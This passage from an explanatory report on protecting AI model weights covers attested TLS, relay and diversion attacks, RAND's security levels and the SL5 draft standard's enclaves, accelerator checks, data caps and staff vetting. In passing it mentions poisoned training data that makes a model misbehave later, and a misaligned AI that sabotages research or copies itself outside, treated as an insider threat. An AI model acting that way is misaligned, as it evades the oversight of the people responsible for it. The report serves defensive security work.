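This approach leaves TLS unchanged. The connection opens before anyone has checked the server's software, so the application has to hold back the user's data until the check succeeds. The server can send new reports later on the same connection, which matters for sessions that last for hours.

Two other proposals use attestation both during and after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake adds complexity without adding security, because the later attestation is needed anyway. They also doubt that any report sent during the handshake can reach level 3 without further assumptions, because the server hasn't finished proving its identity at that stage. Their own method, which changes the server's signature message, reaches only level 2.

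Sardar knows of no attack on attestation after the handshake, and his team believes it can reach level 3. He co-wrote that proposal, so independent analysis would be valuable. In September 2026, all the proposals were still drafts. If the approach holds up, it should prevent relay attacks, even by attackers with a stolen TLS key. It doesn't help against an attacker who can forge reports, since they can write the expected value into a forged report.

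### Which machine, and in whose building

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the research discredits one way of tying attestation to a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. Anjuna sells confidential computing software, but it is right about relay attacks. Diversion is harder to dismiss, because even a better protocol can't detect that the machine is in the attacker's workshop. The phone has a properly secured connection to a genuine processor running the approved program, and the attestation report comes from the machine at the other end.

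*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes between two resources that an attacker might use: a copy of the secrets that let an approved server receive data, and a live protected machine that the client's policy accepts. Tying the attestation report to the connection makes a copied TLS key much less useful, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who physically controls a live machine. To guard against that, the client needs to check which machine it has connected to and who looks after it.

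*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation holding a machine vouch for it, so that a client can reject machines from anywhere else. This would stop an attacker from diverting clients to machines in the attacker's own building. The paper argues that it would also counter relay attacks, assuming nobody can physically attack machines at a trustworthy organisation. That assumption rules out an interposer, but not a software bug that leaks a TLS key from a well-guarded server. It also fails if the attacker is one of the organisation's technicians. Vouching for machines therefore works best alongside a better protocol.

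A model's owner can use both because it knows which servers should receive the weights. A key-release service that encrypts its reply to the loader's public key already resists relays, unless the attacker has stolen the matching private key. If the loader creates a new key pair each time it starts, a stolen key is useful only until the next restart.

WhatsApp users are in a weaker position because they have no list of Meta's processors. A certificate showing that a machine belongs to Meta would protect them from outsiders, but they would still have to trust Meta's guards and technicians.

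## The SL5 draft standard and defence against nation-state attackers

Many of the defences described so far depend on the people who guard and repair the servers. A foreign intelligence service could bribe or threaten those people, get one of its own agents hired, or tamper with a chip before it reaches the building. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published a draft standard for AI companies that want to withstand such an attacker. SL5 is the highest of five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, had proposed two years earlier.

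### Five levels and five attackers

RAND (2024) defined each level by the attacker that a system should be able to stop from stealing model weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, later extended the scale to research ideas and kept the same five attackers:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 |
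| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, or an employee with access | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The SL5 attacker also has skills years ahead of published research and can draw on decades of earlier spying. Even the most capable states mount only a handful of operations at this level, though they can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind in the SL4 row.

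RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attacker's operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

RAND interviewed 32 experts to decide which measures belong at each level. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has tested a set of SL5 measures against a real operation of this kind, so an SL5 label would reflect expert judgement about the measures.

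RAND also wants eight independent layers of security at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 needs four and SL3 needs two. Secure boot and attestation can supply only some of these layers.

### Signed code in the zones that hold weights

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out measures that would let a company reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips, and adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

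The draft would put a company's most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. The model weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave is a group of machines in a single building, with fewer connections than the rest of the network. Training, fine-tuning, inference and other work that needs direct access to the weights would happen inside the enclaves.

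A program may run in a weight enclave only if the company has tested and signed it. Engineers can't write code and try it out in the enclave in the same session. Google exempts some machine-learning development from review, whereas the draft moves such work away from the weights. Elsewhere on the air-gapped network, people and AI models can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments with few privileges.

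This arrangement suits an experiment that trains a small new model, but not one that examines the large model itself. RAND pointed out in 2024 that popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals gives the user full access to the weights. Researchers would need different tools, or would have to wait for their code to be tested and signed each time they changed it.

Code signatures also don't protect a model from harmful data. Training data from outside can contain hidden patterns that make the model misbehave later. The draft requires companies to hold all such data in a separate staging area and screen it before use, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current method reliably detects what a skilled attacker has hidden.

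### Accelerators that can refuse their host

The draft mostly relies on existing government rules for how ordinary servers boot. Its own boot requirements cover accelerators, which must protect the model weights even when an attacker controls the host server.

Such an accelerator must run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and prove its identity and boot measurements with hardware keys that the host can't read. Accelerators must also verify each other's identity and boot measurements in this way before they exchange data, and encrypt everything they send to one another.

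The accelerator controls access to its own memory. It blocks the host from part of that memory before decrypting the incoming weights or prompts there, and it encrypts the results before letting the host read them. An administrator with full control of the host can't override this. The accelerator also checks a signature on every program it runs, including the small programs for individual mathematical operations.

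Thiergart and colleagues are particularly strict about firmware because it carries out all the other protections. An attacker who changed it could turn off memory isolation, encryption and attestation. The AI company therefore depends on how well its chip supplier guards the key that signs the firmware.

Current products fall short of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's protected environment, so an attack on the processor, such as DDRop or Mior, can also undermine the GPU's protection. The draft also requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, but chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

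A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC shows that an accelerator can protect its memory without relying on the main processor. A commercial version could take years, because manufacturers have to add these features before they finalise a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question.

### Approved operations in a harmful order

Individually approved operations can still leak data in combination. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one model weight. A single call reveals almost nothing, but someone who calls it often enough gets the whole model.

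Approved operations can also leak weights when combined. The host tells the accelerator which of an AI model's many small steps to run next. One approved step might move data within the accelerator's memory, and another might send results to the host. A compromised host could try to arrange these steps so that weights end up where the results should be. Every signature would still be valid because the attacker hasn't changed any of the programs.

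Reviewers can't examine every possible sequence of operations. Ten operations can form 100,000 different sequences of five steps, and a real model runs far more than five steps. The draft suggests two remedies. Firmware could allow only approved sequences, as in Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the company could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check that these can't leak data, alone or together. Three large operations can form only 243 sequences of five steps. The company could merge operations without the chip maker's help, but this would make its own software more complicated. It isn't yet clear that either method would work for training or for research on a model's internal workings.

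### A physical cap on outgoing data

Since any of these checks could fail, the draft also limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware at the boundary enforces the limit, so even an intruder who controls every server inside can't exceed it. RAND suggests cables with limited bandwidth.

The draft doesn't set a limit on how much data may leave, but RAND gave several in 2024. At SL3, a server on which researchers can run any code might be limited to releasing 400 kilobytes an hour. At SL4, the data leaving the protected area in a year might be limited to 5% of the size of the weights. At SL5, at most 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network. The table applies these limits to a one-terabyte model and compares them with an ordinary fast connection.

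| Rate | Whole model, 1,000 GB | Compressed copy, 250 GB | A quarter of that copy, 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 5% a year, or 50 GB | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 KB an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 18 years |

The last two columns matter because a thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models often work well with only four bits per weight, so a thief could leave out three-quarters of the data in a 16-bit model. Many models also consist of separate parts, called experts, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. It advises companies to set their limits as if the model were a tenth of its real size or smaller.

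For this model, the SL5 limit is twelve times as high as the SL4 limit. However, SL5 requires several people to review and approve each transfer, and transfers should be rare. A fixed limit in gigabytes protects a small model less well than a percentage limit does.

The cap restricts legitimate use too. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 260 words of plain text. That may be enough for a research team, but not for a chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer, or sending only a plan for an experiment that weaker models outside the enclave can carry out.

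Companies that train one model in several buildings would have a harder problem, since any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training impractical, and mention a daily exchange of disks as a speculative alternative.

Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. The table supports the first group on bulk theft of weights, provided that the hardware covers every route by which data can leave. A cap does much less to protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a spy can learn some of these from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

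### Two people for every sensitive action

The draft requires two people to approve any operation that a company considers especially sensitive, such as copying weights or using the keys that protect them. At least one must be a weight custodian, a member of the most carefully vetted group of staff. The company can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure area.

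A state with a billion dollars can afford to recruit two people and have them conspire. RAND goes further at SL4, where even two people acting together shouldn't be able to reach the machines without someone else's approval. It also suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights take effect, so that other staff have time to object. Such a delay could have helped against the LiteLLM attacker, who used two stolen identities to publish a release.

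The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months. For the two highest levels, it also interviews the employee and their references. Employees at higher levels must report foreign contacts and travel, and custodians face limits on the jobs they can take after leaving. The draft also treats a misaligned AI model, one that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, as a kind of insider.

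A private company can't search intelligence files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign state. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against nation-state attackers and say companies may need the government's help. But in *Security*, a talk she gave before the draft, Thiergart (2025) called US clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreign engineers in positions that would be hard to fill with Americans.

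### Checking chips and suppliers

A spy at a chip factory could add a back door below everything that secure boot checks. The draft therefore requires companies to assess their suppliers continuously, pass the same security terms down to subcontractors and vet outside developers who work on critical parts. Inspectors examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

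Companies must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered chips. If a spy had modified 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. An altered chip in the sample might still pass all three tests.

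The draft avoids relying on a single supplier where possible. Traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a back door in one doesn't expose the data. This is harder to do with accelerators, because few firms make them and an operator can't run one calculation through two brands in a way that hides the weights from both.

### RAND's data centre for finished models

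RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower design for an SL5 facility that runs trained models but doesn't train them. The facility's systems are strictly separated and exchange data through data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. An intruder who breaks into the machine at the receiving end therefore can't send anything back along the same link.

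A model that answers questions has to send its answers out, and a one-way link that carries answers could just as easily carry weights. The design therefore also needs strict control over what crosses between the separated parts. RAND wants mathematical proof that the protocols for these exchanges are correct, similar to Amazon's proof for part of its hypervisor. Such proofs are more practical here because RAND leaves out every feature the building doesn't need. The proofs can't rule out a spy on the staff or an altered chip.

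The software in this data centre is fixed, so there is much less need to decide who may approve changes. An attacker gains little by stealing an engineer's login if the engineer can't install anything. However, a flaw in fixed software is hard to repair. The draft standard also covers training and research, so it has to allow for constant software changes.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, March 2026) makes similar choices for an AI data centre that has to resist attacks by a state. The data centre has custom equipment, few staff on site and no networking, and its users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre provides only limited protection.

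RAND says that companies and governments could now use proven technology to build the data centre it proposes, a marked change from its 2024 view of SL5. The new claim is about a much more limited data centre, which RAND recommends for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND still calls for detailed design work and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

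### Whether the protection is worth the cost

The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without people. A state that stole such a model could remove its safety training and use it to speed up the state's own research, and the company could never take it back. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the market won't provide enough protection by itself, because an AI company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Nevo wants the US government to lead the effort.

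Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Researchers would also lose the freedom to try code directly on the most capable models, and engineers might have to work inside shielded buildings without phones or video calls. In her talk, Thiergart said that splitting up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make AI companies prohibitively slow. She also asked whether a company could serve a model to anyone under SL5. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

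The task force proposes preparing now and deciding later whether to switch to SL5. This is sensible for chips, because a company can ask for better memory protection without changing how its researchers work today. It is less convincing for buildings and vetting programmes, which cost a great deal even if the company never uses them for SL5. A company could also adopt some measures separately. For example, a cap on outgoing data would be useful well before the company had eight layers of security.

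The US government has begun to produce its own guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, but its recommendations are basic.

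### How far AI companies have got

No major AI developer appears to have announced reaching SL5. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, a few might have started on SL4 and some were well below. This was her own impression, as the companies hadn't published their levels.

Nevo also reported that Google DeepMind intended at the time to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had promised no specific security measures for comparable models. Both companies may have changed their plans since. Anthropic describes confidential inference as part of its work to protect Claude from the kinds of attackers covered by RAND's scale, but it does not claim to have reached that goal.
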